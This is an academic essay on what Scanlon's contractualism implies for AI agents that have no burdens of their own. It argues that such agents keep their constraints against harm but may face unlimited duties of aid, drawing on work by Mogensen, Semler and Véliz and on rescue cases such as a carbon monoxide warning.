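# Contractualism and AI Agents with No Burdens of Their Own: Duties to Aid and Constraints Against Harm

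## Scanlon's contractualism and the argument about agents without burdens

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon introduced in a 1982 essay and developed in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that people should act in ways they can justify to one another. An act is wrong, roughly, if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Scanlon was thinking of human beings, whose lives go better or worse depending on the principles that people around them follow. An AI agent might follow moral principles reliably but have no life that they could affect, so nothing a principle required of it would be a burden. It is not obvious what contractualism implies for such an agent. Perhaps it must help everyone it can, without limit, since helping never burdens it. Perhaps the prohibitions on harming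 people also bind it exactly as they bind a human being, since the victims are the same.

The idea of explaining morality through a contract appears in Plato's *Republic*, as Suikkanen notes in *Contractualism*, and Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau each built on it. One modern branch, contractarianism, identifies moral rules with those that self-interested parties would accept because each gains from them. Its best-known recent defender is David Gauthier. Scanlon's theory belongs to another branch, which starts from the equal moral standing of persons. His theory involves no bargaining and, strictly speaking, no agreement. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper he presented in 2025, Scanlon somewhat regrets the name he gave his view, because it suggests that morality rests on a real or imagined agreement. He thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles.

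The theory also covers only part of what people call morality. Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, confines it to "what we owe to each other" and leaves out faults such as neglecting one's own talents. He thinks animal suffering also gives people moral reasons, but of a different kind, because contractualism describes a relation between beings who can each weigh reasons.

### The formula at work

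In Scanlon's 1998 formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives in full, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles for conduct "that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". Hieronymi's *Of Metaethics and Motivation* uses another of Scanlon's formulations, in which an act is wrong if and only if people could reasonably reject every principle that permitted it. These people are looking for principles that others with the same aim could not reject. The second formulation is easier to use. Showing that an act is wrong requires showing that every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected, while one permissive principle that nobody could reasonably reject is enough to show that the act is permissible.

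For Scanlon, a person can reasonably reject a principle if she has sufficient reason to refuse it after considering other people's reasons for wanting it. Disliking the principle is not enough. If a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden somebody else a good deal more, I have no reasonable complaint. Nor does the test depend on whether people would in fact object. Some people are so modest that they put up with being treated badly, and, as Suikkanen points out, a test of actual acceptance would permit mistreating them.

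Suikkanen illustrates the procedure with an act that people enjoy doing to others and that does the victim only trivial harm on any one occasion. Suikkanen does not name the act, but a practical joke is one example. We start with two principles, one that permits practical jokes and one that forbids them, and imagine each in general use. Each principle creates several standpoints, or positions a person can occupy under it. Under the permitting principle, the joker gets some mild amusement, while a frequent target suffers trivial harms that add up to a serious one. Under the forbidding principle, the joker goes without the amusement and the target is spared the harm.

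A burden is anything about living under a principle that gives someone a personal reason to reject it. The target's burden under the permitting principle is months of accumulated misery, while the joker's burden under the forbidding principle is the loss of a little fun. These are the strongest reasons on either side, and the target's is plainly weightier. So the target can reasonably reject the permitting principle, no one can reasonably reject the forbidding one, and the jokes are wrong.

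### Why principles and not single acts

The harm of one joke and the pleasure of one laugh might be about equal. The harm becomes serious only when we consider how a general permission affects a life over time. Scanlon borrows a larger example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. One act of pollution may cost each person affected less than ten cents, or shorten their life by less than a minute, and seem not to matter, but many such acts by many people add up to a heavy loss for each person.

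Small burdens add up for agents as well. Scanlon adapts Peter Singer's case of a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a pond. In Scanlon's version, the passer-by lives near the pond. If unsupervised children often play there and the passer-by often walks past, a duty to rescue them that is light on any one day could become heavy over time.

People also have reason to want what Scanlon, following John Stuart Mill, calls security, which is justified confidence that others will not treat them, or call upon them, in certain ways. A person wants strangers to stay out of her house, and she also wants to know that they will. Such reasons help shape the principle governing promises. It would be too strict to require people to keep a promise even when breaking it was the only way to help someone in desperate need. But if a promise lapsed whenever a third party stood to gain more from its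 being broken, nobody could rely on promises. The acceptable principle lies between these two, and Scanlon admits that he cannot state the exception exactly. It depends partly on how much a given exception would damage the general practice of giving and relying on assurances, which one cannot judge from the consequences of a single broken promise.

The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks this approach is a mistake. Real legislators can ask what effects a law would have because enforcement secures a high level of compliance. Murphy argues that a moral theorist is not entitled to assume that everybody will accept a principle, and that what would happen if they did has no bearing on how anyone should act now. The objection has some force against the pollution example, and Scanlon has changed his view of such cases. He now thinks that most wrongs of that sort consist in breaking an established and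 justified norm, and that where no such norm exists, the main duty is to help establish one. The objection has less force in cases of bodily harm, because my reason for wanting a particular person to accept a principle against killing or injuring me does not depend on how many other people accept it.

### Which reasons count

A principle can be rejected only for generic reasons, meaning reasons that anyone in the relevant standpoint would have, whatever their particular aims or tastes. Bodily injury, losing control over one's own body, and being unable to rely on what others say are all reasons of this kind. The objection to practical jokes from the target's standpoint is just as strong even if one target happens to enjoy the attention.

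The reasons must also be personal, meaning that they come from how a principle affects the life of the person who has them. No one can object on behalf of the world at large, and several people can't pool their small complaints into one large one. In Scanlon's example, a technician called Jones is trapped under fallen equipment in a television transmitter room, suffering very painful electric shocks while millions watch the World Cup final. Freeing him means cutting off the broadcast for fifteen minutes. No viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as Jones's, and on the 1998 theory the number of viewers makes no difference. Scanlon has since changed his mind about how numbers count among the reasons *against* rejecting a principle, but he still holds that a reason *for* rejecting one must belong to a single person.

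The restriction to personal reasons also helps answer a common complaint that the test of reasonable rejection is redundant. Critics argue that if a principle can be rejected because it leads to pain, we could simply say that the pain makes the act wrong. Ridge (2001) replies that they overlook Scanlon's requirement that the reasons be agent-relative, meaning that they refer back to the person who has them. The reason must be that the pain would be *mine*, not just that there would be pain. Ridge concedes that the complaint might be sound if impersonal reasons counted. Since they don't, the test contributes something by turning many people's separate stakes in a principle into a verdict that applies to everyone.

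Finally, a reason for rejection may not presuppose that the act in question is wrong, because the theory is meant to explain wrongness. Scanlon's example is whether a healthy person may keep an organ that someone else needs more. Replying that people have a right to their organs is not enough, because the person who needs one can ask why she should accept that, and the answer has to mention what people stand to lose or gain. Other principles may be held fixed while one is examined, but each must be open to examination in turn. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an early critic, thought this got the explanation backwards, since people would agree to disallow an act because it is so obviously wrong. Suikkanen replies that a theory cannot fairly be asked to drop the restriction that keeps it from being circular. That seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves a difficulty, which Scanlon writes that he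 is still struggling with, about how much moral opinion enters unnoticed when someone judges that one reason is sufficient and another is not.

Under this last rule, one cannot argue that an AI agent must never harm people because harming people is wrong, or that it need not help because nobody has a right to its help. Both conclusions must rest on the reasons of people in various standpoints.

### Harming, failing to help, and permission to do less than the best

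Many philosophers believe that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself, a view called the doctrine of doing and allowing. For example, a surgeon who kills a patient does harm, while a surgeon who fails to operate on someone already dying allows it. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh defines the doctrine as the view that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it.

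A constraint is a moral prohibition on harming someone that can hold even when harming would produce the better outcome, which makes it more than a stronger reason. The standard example is killing one person so that his organs can save five others. In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon treats this as clearly wrong because saving the five does not justify an exception to the prohibition on killing. An option, by contrast, is a moral permission *not* to do what would be best overall, usually because of the burden on the agent. Someone relies on an option when she spends a free Saturday with friends instead of raising money for a hospital.

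Moral theories that include constraints against harming people usually also include options, which are permissions to pursue personal ends when one could do more good by acting otherwise. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a model constitution in the style of deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. One of its articles makes causing harm weightier than allowing it. Another bars agents from violating a constraint even to prevent similar or worse violations by others. A third gives agents options within the constraints. But constraints and options can be separated. An agent with no personal ends has no use for options, while prohibitions on harming would still protect people from it. We can at least describe an agent with constraints and no options, which could never kill one person to save five or take a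 day off when it could do more good by working.

### The argument

Contractualism seems to lead to exactly that description, because constraints and options appear to rest on the reasons of different people. Victims have reason to reject a principle permitting harm because of what the harm would do to them, while helpers have reason to reject a principle demanding endless help because of what helping would do to them. The helper's burden matters in Scanlon's account, which Hieronymi quotes, of reading Singer on famine. He was struck not only by how much good he could do, but also by the thought that it would be wrong not to help when he could do it "at so little cost to myself". In the 2025 paper, too, his case for a limit on the duty of aid (the requirement to prevent or relieve harm that one did not cause) relies heavily on what potential helpers have reason to want, above all the security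 of not being at everyone's call.

A burden-free agent can follow moral principles but has no personal reasons to reject them. Having no such reasons is different from never complaining, since a meek person who never objects to anything still has burdens, and a machine that never objects might too.

1. People can reasonably reject principles that permit others to harm them, because of what the harm would do to them as victims.
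2. The limits on duties of aid rest on the burdens that helping places on the helper.
3. Some AI agents have no burdens.
4. No one else's burdens take the place of the helper's in setting a limit.
5. So these agents have no limits on their duties of aid, and they keep their constraints against harming.

If a principle allows a burden-free agent to stop helping after a certain point, someone who still needs help has a personal reason to reject it. A tired human helper would have a reason on the other side, and one would have to judge which reason was sufficient. The burden-free agent has no such reason, by premise 3, and nobody else supplies one, by premise 4, so even a modest need is enough to reject the principle. A victim also has an objection to a principle that allows the agent to injure people, and removing the agent's burdens does not change that objection.

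"No limits" means that the agent may never decline to help because it has already done enough. It does not mean that the agent must do the impossible or that it may break a constraint to help.

The report turns next to what can count as a burden, which determines whether any agent could lack every kind of burden, as premise 3 says. It then tests premise 2 against rescue cases in which helping places no burden on the helper. Premise 2 comes up again in the dispute over how much contractualism demands of human beings, because the limit that protects them may not depend on the helper's burdens in the way the argument supposes. The report then considers whether premise 3 affects the principles at all. Generic reasons belong to standpoints, so if humans and machines share the single standpoint of "helper", a machine's lack of burdens may change nothing. The report tests premise 4 by looking for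 burdens on other people that could restore a limit.

The remaining tests concern harm. Premise 1 says that victims have a power to reject, and the first test is to explain where that power comes from. A harder test is the case in which harming one person would save several others, who also have lives to lose. Some permissions to harm, such as self-defence, may depend on the agent's own interests, so premise 1 may leave an agent without burdens under stricter constraints than a human being. Social contracts based on mutual advantage pose a different kind of challenge to premise 1, because under them a victim with nothing to offer may have no power to reject anything.

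## What counts as a burden, and whether an AI can lack them all

Premise 3 is that some AI agents have no burdens. This could mean that they have no conscious experience, that they have no welfare, that they have no personal reasons of any kind, or only that each thing they do burdens them very little. These descriptions are easy to confuse because a pocket calculator fits all four. More interesting cases fit only some of the descriptions, and the argument depends on just one of them.

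### Four things "no burdens" can mean

A being is conscious, in the relevant sense, if there is something it is like to be that being. It has welfare if its life can go better or worse for it. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, who are conscious much as we are and have intellectual and moral goals, but never feel pleasure, pain, joy or sorrow. If welfare depends on such feelings, Vulcans are conscious but have no welfare. It may also be possible to have welfare without being conscious. Some followers of Aristotle think that a living thing flourishes by developing its natural capacities. On their view, a tree that gets no light is doing badly, although it is not conscious.

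An agent without welfare might still have personal reasons. Suppose a Vulcan has spent nine years compiling a dictionary of a dying language, and a principle requires her to stop work on it whenever anyone could use help. She would feel nothing when she stopped, but she may still have a reason to object, because other people's requests would decide what she does with her life.

Having no burdens is also different from using few resources for each act. The passer-by who lives near Scanlon's pond loses little by any one rescue but a good deal by a lifetime of them. Conversely, an agent that runs on somebody else's electricity might have no personal reasons even though each of its acts is expensive. Any objection to that expense would come from the person who pays the bill, so it bears on premise 4.

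The argument works only if the helper has no personal reasons to weigh against giving aid. Even a small burden per act would be such a reason. An agent's lack of consciousness or welfare rules out personal reasons only if they cannot exist without consciousness or welfare. So a developer who showed that a system felt nothing would not yet have shown that premise 3 was true of it.

An agent with no burdens can still be vulnerable. People can damage it, retrain it or switch it off, but it has no reason of its own to mind. This differs from the "pure agent" described in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011), which, like Aristotle's God, acts on the world while nothing in the world can act on it.

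### Objections that do not come from welfare

Scanlon's theory allows objections that have nothing to do with welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Contractualism* compares a policy that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. The losers are equally badly off under both, but a loser under the racist policy can also object that it treats her race as a reason for burdening her. In another example, a lawn will survive as long as nine people in ten keep off it. Someone who would rather nobody walked on the grass, and so isn't asking for the pleasure of walking there herself, can still object to a rule that lets only a privileged racial minority do so.

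Suikkanen lists poverty and ill health among the burdens that people can cite, along with being unable to be autonomous or to choose freely. These last two matter for duties of aid. A principle that demanded all my time and energy for charity would leave no room for my own projects, and I might object that it failed to respect me as a person, regardless of how tired or unhappy it made me. An agent that could not be tired or unhappy might make the same objection, provided it had projects.

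Since reasons for rejection must be personal, the Vulcan cannot object that the dying language deserves a record, because that is a reason for anybody to want the dictionary. She has to object that she loses control over her own activity. *Contractualism, Personal Values, and Well-Being* (2014) distinguishes a reason to prefer one's own situation from a reason to prefer that the world be a certain way. I may have excellent reasons to want the Grand Canyon to survive without thinking that my own situation depends on it.

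The same paper raises a difficulty for Scanlon that could rescue the argument. Philosophers commonly take well-being to consist in whatever is intrinsically good for a person, and control over one's own life and respect are presumably good for the person who has them. In this broad sense, every personal reason looks like a reason of well-being, so an agent without well-being would have no personal reasons after all. The paper considers two narrower accounts of well-being that might keep the two kinds of reason distinct. On Stephen Darwall's account, something is good for you if there is reason to want it that depends on your being worthy of care. The other account, which draws on Brad Hooker's work, connects what is bad for someone with what ought to make us feel sorry for them. On this second account, we might see no cause to feel sorry for the Vulcan lexicographer and still think that she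 had a complaint.

If "welfare" is understood broadly, we can safely infer that an AI with no welfare has no burdens, but it is much harder to show that an AI has no welfare. We would have to show both that the AI feels nothing and that control over its own activity could not be good for it.

### Autonomy without feeling

Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues in detail that others could wrong an agent whom they could neither benefit nor harm. He imagines Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do and acts on her conclusions. Her judgments about what is valuable are reasonably accurate and coherent, she is good at finding out facts, and nobody has manipulated her into holding her values. Mogensen considers this enough for autonomy and does not include feelings among the conditions.

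Mogensen then argues that without feelings Artemis has no welfare. This is obvious if welfare consists in pleasure, but less so if it consists in getting what one desires, since Artemis has goals. Mogensen replies that the relevant kind of desire involves some warmth towards its object. When people do something purely because they think they ought to, with no positive feeling, we usually describe them as acting against their own interests. More generally, he thinks that something cannot be good for a person who feels no warmth towards it. He gives the example of Stan, a lawyer who sincerely believes that life in a small town near his family would be best for him, but who turns glum, never smiles and struggles to get out of bed whenever he visits. Mogensen thinks Stan is mistaken about what is good for him. Since Artemis feels no warmth towards anything, Mogensen concludes that nothing is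 good for her.

A critic may reply that a being without feelings couldn't really act, because action requires desire. Mogensen answers with Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't enjoy it and sees no good in it. His disposition helps cause what he does but doesn't make it sensible. A feeling could make it sensible, but Mogensen argues that a belief that the act was worthwhile could too, and Artemis has such beliefs.

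The argument from autonomy to moral standing starts with a human case. If your housemate is vegan, it is wrong to slip meat into her lentil stew for the sake of her health, and it is just as wrong if she avoids meat for ethical reasons rather than for her own good. You fail to respect her authority over her own conduct. Artemis has that authority too. Mogensen also draws on Chalmers's thought that it would be monstrous to kill any number of Vulcans to give a small benefit to a creature with feelings, such as a juicy berry to a hamster. Chalmers attributes this to the Vulcans' consciousness, but Mogensen doubts that consciousness is enough. A sea creature whose entire mental life was one low, muffled tone would be conscious, but it is not clear that it would matter much more than an unconscious organism.

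*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) makes a similar distinction. It says that convenience does not justify lying to a robot that is an agent, but that it is doubtful whether machines as we normally conceive them could give us a duty to promote their happiness.

Artemis creates a difficulty for premise 3, although Mogensen is not writing about contractualism. If others can wrong her by interfering with her choices, they have to justify themselves to her, and she can object to a principle that requires her to help anyone who asks. It is harder to tell how much her objection would weigh. Mogensen thinks that duties of aid depend especially on welfare. Someone who needs money for food has a claim on us that someone who wants money for his church does not, even if he cares more about his church than about eating. So Artemis could not ask for much help. She might still be able to refuse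 to give it, since a person who wants to be left alone is asking for less than a person who wants a donation. Her objection would surely be outweighed by that of somebody whose life was in danger, but it might outweigh that of somebody who wanted a menu proofread.

One objection is that Artemis may have welfare after all, because some philosophers count knowledge or self-government itself as part of welfare. Mogensen concedes that he cannot always show that she lacks such goods. Her having welfare would not make premise 3 any easier to defend. A critic could also object that developers train values into AI systems, and that this is the kind of implanting of values that Artemis has escaped. But Mogensen offers his conditions as sufficient for autonomy, not necessary, so a system that failed one of them might still be autonomous.

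### Agents that nobody can wrong

Premise 3 requires an agent that is bound by morality but has no complaints of its own. The philosopher Jen Semler describes something very close to this in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). She defines a moral agent as, roughly, an entity that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She argues that this takes four capacities (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) and that all four can exist without consciousness.

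An intentional action is one that beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way, so Semler asks whether any of these must involve experience. Someone who packs a passport for Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. A lecturer may want a marker to write on the whiteboard without craving it. Some theories tie desire to pleasure, but Semler replies that if getting what we desire causes the pleasure, then the pleasure and the desire are separate things. An agent does need information that its memory and reasoning can use, and a machine might have that without experiencing anything.

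Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, takes such agents for granted and asks what place they should have. She supposes that they reason reliably and act from morality rather than merely in line with it. Unlike human beings, they would still lack moral patiency, the status of a being that matters morally for its own sake. Partly for that reason, she thinks we should sometimes prefer a human decision-maker to an artificial one, such as when a decision depends on relationships or certain kinds of responsibility.

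If Semler is right, her agents satisfy premise 3, or very nearly. No one owes them anything for their own sake, so it is hard to see what personal reason they could have to reject a principle. Mogensen's argument challenges this. If an unconscious agent could have all of Artemis's abilities, it looks to him like a prejudice to say that overriding a conscious agent's choices wrongs her but overriding the unconscious agent's choices does not wrong it. He is also inclined to doubt that such an agent is possible. Some patients with damage to the visual system can guess correctly about objects in a region where they see nothing, yet they don't seem justified in believing that the objects are there. If rational belief requires experience in this way, Semler's agents could not be autonomous as Artemis is.

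Semler's conditions for moral agency and Mogensen's conditions for autonomy both include competent moral judgment and responsiveness to reasons. This overlap is a problem for the argument, because the more ability we require of an agent before we say that moral principles bind it, the harder it is to claim that it has no authority over its own conduct that others must respect.

One solution is to suppose that the agent has the abilities but no projects. If Artemis had no dictionary to finish, and her only aim was to act as morality required, a principle requiring her to help at every opportunity would not interfere with any other aim. She could still object to people lying to her or tampering with her judgment, but the conclusion about unlimited aid requires only that she have no personal reason to reject principles that require her to help. This narrower version of premise 3 is much easier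 to believe, though it assumes that the absence of projects can mark a standpoint of its own, and is not just a peculiarity of Artemis that has no bearing on generic reasons.

### Whether a moral agent has to feel

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, denies that such agents are possible. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep its promises and sometimes betray people, as human beings do, but it would feel nothing. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent. If a woman asks the zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, it may do so, but Véliz doubts that something that has never felt pain is responding to the reason she gave. Véliz also argues that values could be at most items on a list with numbers attached for a thing without feelings. As further evidence, Véliz cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments fluently, but who lack guilt and sympathy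 and, in Véliz's view, therefore cannot appreciate morality.

This would mean that the argument applied to almost no machines. A machine would have to feel something to be an agent with duties, but if it could feel pleasure and pain, it would have personal reasons like anybody else. The only exception would be one that could suffer, but never from helping.

Véliz writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons and that one can only program it. That fits the software that sorted job applications in 2021 better than it fits present language models, whose answers often change when a user offers an argument. Véliz's central claim, however, is about feeling, and better behaviour doesn't refute it. The example of the radio man counts against this claim. If believing that an act is worthwhile can make sense of doing it, then a zombie that believes a woman's foot hurts, and that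 this matters, may have a reason to get off her foot even if it doesn't know what pain is like.

### If machines are not agents

Semler lists Talbot, Jenkins and Purves among those who hold that robots lack the mental capacities for moral agency because they are not conscious. If that is right, constraints against harm do not apply to robots any more than duties to aid do. Constraints apply only to agents, which is why a landslide that buries a village does not violate one.

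Philosophers who write about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons have run into a version of this problem. My right not to be harmed normally corresponds to other people's duty not to harm me, so violating the right means breaching the duty. Suppose a driverless car runs me over, and it acts so independently of its makers that nobody can trace the accident to a human failing. If the car has no duties, it seems that no one has violated my right. One response is to accept this and call the accident bad luck, like a lightning strike. That is hard to accept because victims of rights violations can usually claim compensation, while victims of lightning cannot.

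Another response is that a thing without moral agency can violate rights, as Thomson argued in *The Realm of Rights*. Jeff McMahan objects that morality cannot constrain a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate anyone's rights. A third response is to build machines that act as though they had duties by following a moral rulebook, much as the man in John Searle's "Chinese room" produces correct Chinese sentences by following instructions he doesn't understand. The usual objection is that such a machine would not recognise moral reasons as moral, could not reason through a new dilemma and would not care about getting it right.

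A contractualist has more reason to favour the rulebook than this complaint suggests. Potential victims chiefly want not to be injured by anyone or anything, and to be able to count on this. A machine that reliably kept to the rules would give them both. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* similarly argues that robots can work unsupervised as long as their behaviour conforms to moral norms and we can judge its effects right or wrong. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, takes a halfway position. She distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who can be responsible for them, so a machine might act wrongly without being a fit target for blame.

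Even if no principle binds the machine, a constraint against harm still binds the people who build and run it, because victims can reject a principle that lets those people release machines that injure others. But the duty of aid is no longer unlimited, because if the machine is only a tool, the duty to use it for others' benefit falls on its owners, who have burdens of their own.

### What researchers know about present systems

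In the same thesis, completed in January 2025, Semler concludes that existing AI systems are not moral agents. She finds that large language models and systems that learn by trial and error from rewards show only minimal moral competence. She also finds that they lack mental states, both on theories that require internal representations and on theories that require the right patterns of behaviour. Her conclusion predates two years of rapid progress. The parts that rest on behaviour are the most open to doubt, because an agent that pursued a plan coherently for days would fit some theories of belief and intention much better than a chatbot did.

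Also in January 2025, Mogensen granted for the sake of argument that no autonomous agents without welfare existed yet, but thought they might before long. He cites a 2023 expert report by Butlin and colleagues, which found that conscious AI could realistically be built in the near term if consciousness depends only on how a system is organised. He also cites the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who expects early artificial consciousness to lack convincing emotion because emotion is anchored in bodily sensations. An AI that fit both predictions would be something like a Vulcan, and would be a poor example of a burden-free agent if Mogensen is right about autonomy.

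This uncertainty matters little for premise 3 in theory, because the premise says only that *some* AI agents have no burdens and can be read as being about possible agents. It matters much more when someone applies the argument to an actual system. In Scanlon's account, generic reasons depend on "commonly available information about what people have reason to want", and we have plenty of such information about humans but hardly any about machines. Scanlon suggests that a trustee could receive justifications on behalf of an animal. A trustee might do the same for an AI system, but would need to know what to object to.

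Contractualists who assess principles in advance discount each burden by how improbable it is. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that constant work is as bad for an AI system as losing every evening would be for a person. The system's objection then has a tenth of the weight that the person's would have. The claim of a man who needs an ambulance easily outweighs that objection, but the claim of someone who wants a rhyme for a birthday card perhaps doesn't. Contractualists who look back at what actually happened would give the burden its full weight if it turned out to be real and none if it didn't, which doesn't help anyone who has to decide now. Applying the discount to AI systems also extends it beyond its original purpose, because it was meant for risks to people who certainly have interests, and here it is uncertain whether there is anyone to have them.

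Firm evidence that a system had welfare would not settle the question either, because the system might suffer when users abused it but be indifferent to how many of them it helped.

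## Duties to rescue and to help when helping costs nothing

According to Premise 2, the limits on duties of aid rest on the burdens that helping places on the helper. Both of Scanlon's principles of aid seem to support this, because they mention what the helper has to give up. An agent without burdens gives up nothing, so we can test the premise by removing the helper's sacrifice from each principle and seeing whether any limit remains. The test assumes that there can be principles specifically for agents of this kind, which is a separate question.

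### The rescue principle and the principle of helpfulness

*Contractualism and Poverty Relief* (Gilabert, 2007) quotes the rescue principle from Scanlon's 1998 book. Under this principle, if you are "presented with a situation" where you could prevent something very bad or relieve someone's dire plight by making a "slight (or even moderate) sacrifice", it is wrong not to make it. Scanlon's examples of dire plights are immediate danger of death, starvation, great pain and living at bare subsistence.

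The principle of helpfulness applies even to people who are not desperate. Scanlon imagines that I have information that would save another person a great deal of time and effort in pursuing her life's project. He thinks it would surely be wrong to keep it from her, simply out of indifference, when I have "no compelling reason" to do so. Gilabert gives the example of telling a friend about a job opening in her field, and describes this as help that involves no sacrifice at all. Scanlon's phrase is "no significant sacrifice", in a passage quoted in Liao's 2002 review of the book, also titled *What We Owe to Each Other*. So the duty holds even if helping is a minor nuisance.

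The two principles look like two points on a single scale. A helper must accept a moderate sacrifice when the need is dire, but only an insignificant one when the need is milder. Scanlon does not say how slight a need could be and still create a duty if helping required no sacrifice. He had no reason to, since human helpers always give up at least a moment of their time.

We can derive the rescue principle by comparing it with what Gilabert calls Charity, the principle that giving aid is good but withholding it is not wrong. Under Charity, someone drowning in Singer's pond dies if the passer-by chooses not to help. Under the rescue principle, the passer-by ruins some clothes and arrives late. The drowning person has a much stronger objection, so she can reasonably reject Charity, and the passer-by cannot reasonably reject the rescue principle.

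In his 2025 paper, however, Scanlon considers more than a single rescue. He weighs people's reasons for wanting a general ability to demand aid in circumstances of a certain kind against their reasons for wanting to be free of a general requirement to give it. Human beings have reasons of both sorts, because anyone might fall into a pond or walk past someone who has. In the pond case, Scanlon stipulates that the requirement burdens rescuers relatively little, and being rescued is just as valuable to someone who may have to rescue others in turn. The reason for wanting the requirement is therefore clearly stronger.

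The principle of helpfulness follows from the same comparison, with less at stake on both sides. If people may withhold useful information out of indifference, the woman with the project may lose months of work, whereas requiring them to share it takes a minute of somebody's time. This comparison explains why it would be unreasonable to reject the principle, though Scanlon leaves most of the explanation to the reader. Liao complains that Scanlon never gives one and suspects that he is merely reporting an intuition.

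### A sufficient condition, not a ceiling

Under the principle, failing to help is wrong if the sacrifice is "slight (or even moderate)", but the principle leaves open whether it is also wrong when the sacrifice is larger. Scanlon allows that there "may be stronger principles requiring a higher level of sacrifice", although Gilabert notes that Scanlon doesn't mention a plausible candidate. Elizabeth Ashford has since proposed one.

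The limits in Scanlon's discussion come from elsewhere. One is that when we apply the rescue principle, we have to take account of what a person has already given, so that the principle does not demand an unlimited sacrifice in small instalments. Gilabert contrasts this with Singer's approach, which seems to allow us to compare the giver's loss with the recipient's gain separately for each donation. Each donation costs the giver less than it benefits the recipient, so the comparison can be repeated until the giver is destitute.

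Scanlon also considers a principle that would require us, in every decision, to give our own interests no more weight than the similar interests of others. He calls it "intolerably intrusive". It would constantly disrupt the projects and relationships we have strong reason to value, so anyone who has them can reasonably reject it.

Both limits depend on the helper having something to lose. *What we owe to distant others* (Wenar 2003) describes the general pattern as a conflict between two complaints. The complaint of disadvantage is that a principle leaves some people badly off when another principle would leave no one that badly off. The complaint of sacrifice is that a principle takes too much from some people for the benefit it brings others. A rich man should give some money to the destitute family at his door, but he need not give up his whole fortune if this would give the family only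 one extra penny. Wenar thinks contractualism gives no guidance on how much sacrifice is enough between these extremes.

### Setting the helper's cost to zero

If helping takes nothing from the helper, the sacrifice clause of the rescue principle is always met, and the principle requires us to prevent something very bad, or relieve a dire plight, whenever we can. Where the need is dire, it also no longer matters whether we follow Scanlon, Ashford or Singer, because they disagree about how much a helper must give up.

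Repetition makes no difference either. If each rescue imposes a burden *c* on the helper, then *n* rescues impose a burden of *n* × *c*, and for a human being this total eventually becomes large enough to matter. If *c* is zero, the total is zero for any *n*, even when previous contributions are counted, as Scanlon instructs. A very small burden, by contrast, can add up. A system that gave up a tenth of a second a million times would lose nearly 28 hours, which it could cite as a burden if it had any reason to mind losing the time.

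Scanlon says that the burden on a passer-by who lives near the pond may grow if other people fail to do their part. Her total burden also gives her a reason to object if people take no steps towards a better arrangement, such as a fence, a lifeguard or a rule that parents must not let small children play there alone. A burden-free rescuer would have no such objection, however many other people walked past. The case for the fence would then have to rest on the children's safety alone, and it would be weaker if the rescuer never missed a child.

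Even when the benefit is small, an agent with no burdens of its own has no complaint of sacrifice, in Wenar's terms, so only the complaint of disadvantage remains. If an agent with no use for money controlled the rich man's fortune, and nobody else had any claim on it or any better use for it, the agent would have to hand over the whole fortune to provide the extra penny. The middle cases would no longer be hard, since they were hard only because both complaints had some weight. The intrusive principle would not intrude on the agent either, because it has no interests of its own to favour.

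### The Warning case

Suppose a property company uses an AI system to look for duplicate invoices from the firms that service its boilers. One invoice has a file of sensor readings attached, which shows that carbon monoxide is building up in a flat. The tenant has no connection to the system or its task. Her phone number is in the file, and the system can text her.

The tenant can reasonably reject a principle that allows the system to carry on with the invoices, because it would leave her to die, whereas a principle requiring a warning would take nothing from the system, so the system could not object to it. (Warnings can burden other people, such as the company or a neighbour woken by a false alarm, but suppose that this one doesn't burden anyone much.) The tenant also wants to be able to count on a warning from anything that reads her sensor data and detects that she is in danger. Scanlon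 regards being able to rely on assistance as a form of security in its own right.

A human bookkeeper who found the same readings would also have to warn the tenant. Suppose it takes her twenty minutes to find the number, get through and persuade a sceptical stranger to leave the flat. That is a slight sacrifice for a life, and the rescue principle clearly requires it. But if she found a case like this every day, she would spend about 122 hours a year on warnings, or three working weeks. She could cite that burden as a reason to reject a principle that required her to go on indefinitely. It might not excuse her from the next call, with somebody's life at stake, but it would still be a relevant objection. The AI system would have sacrificed nothing after a year of daily warnings, so it would have no more reason to reject the principle than it had on the first day.

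The difference is greater still if the helper would have to look for people in danger. Scanlon's principle applies when you are "presented with a situation", a condition missing from the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Contractualism*. The bookkeeper is not presented with the readings in files she never opens, and it would be absurd to require her to spend her evenings searching them, because the search would consume her life. Searching would not burden the system, so it could not give that reason to a tenant who asked why it was permissible not to look in the next folder, which held his readings. A burden-free agent's duty to rescue therefore seems to include a duty to search, unless other people have reason to object. They may well have, because few of us want a machine to read every file about us in case we are in danger.

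### Small wants and peculiar ones

The system also notices that the boiler firm has overcharged another tenant by £300 and misspelt a third tenant's middle name. Neither error is very bad for the tenant affected, so the rescue principle does not apply to either. This remains true when helping places no burden on the helper, because the helper's burden does not affect how bad the harm is.

The system may still have a duty to speak up. The "very bad" clause, like the clause about sacrifice, is part of a sufficient condition for a duty, so a case outside it may come under another principle. The £300 case probably comes under the principle of helpfulness, at least if the tenant is short of money. The middle name case does not obviously come under either principle, so we have to go back to the method behind them. The third tenant has a slight reason to want to know about the mistake, since it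 might cause trouble at a bank one day, and the system has no reason to keep quiet.

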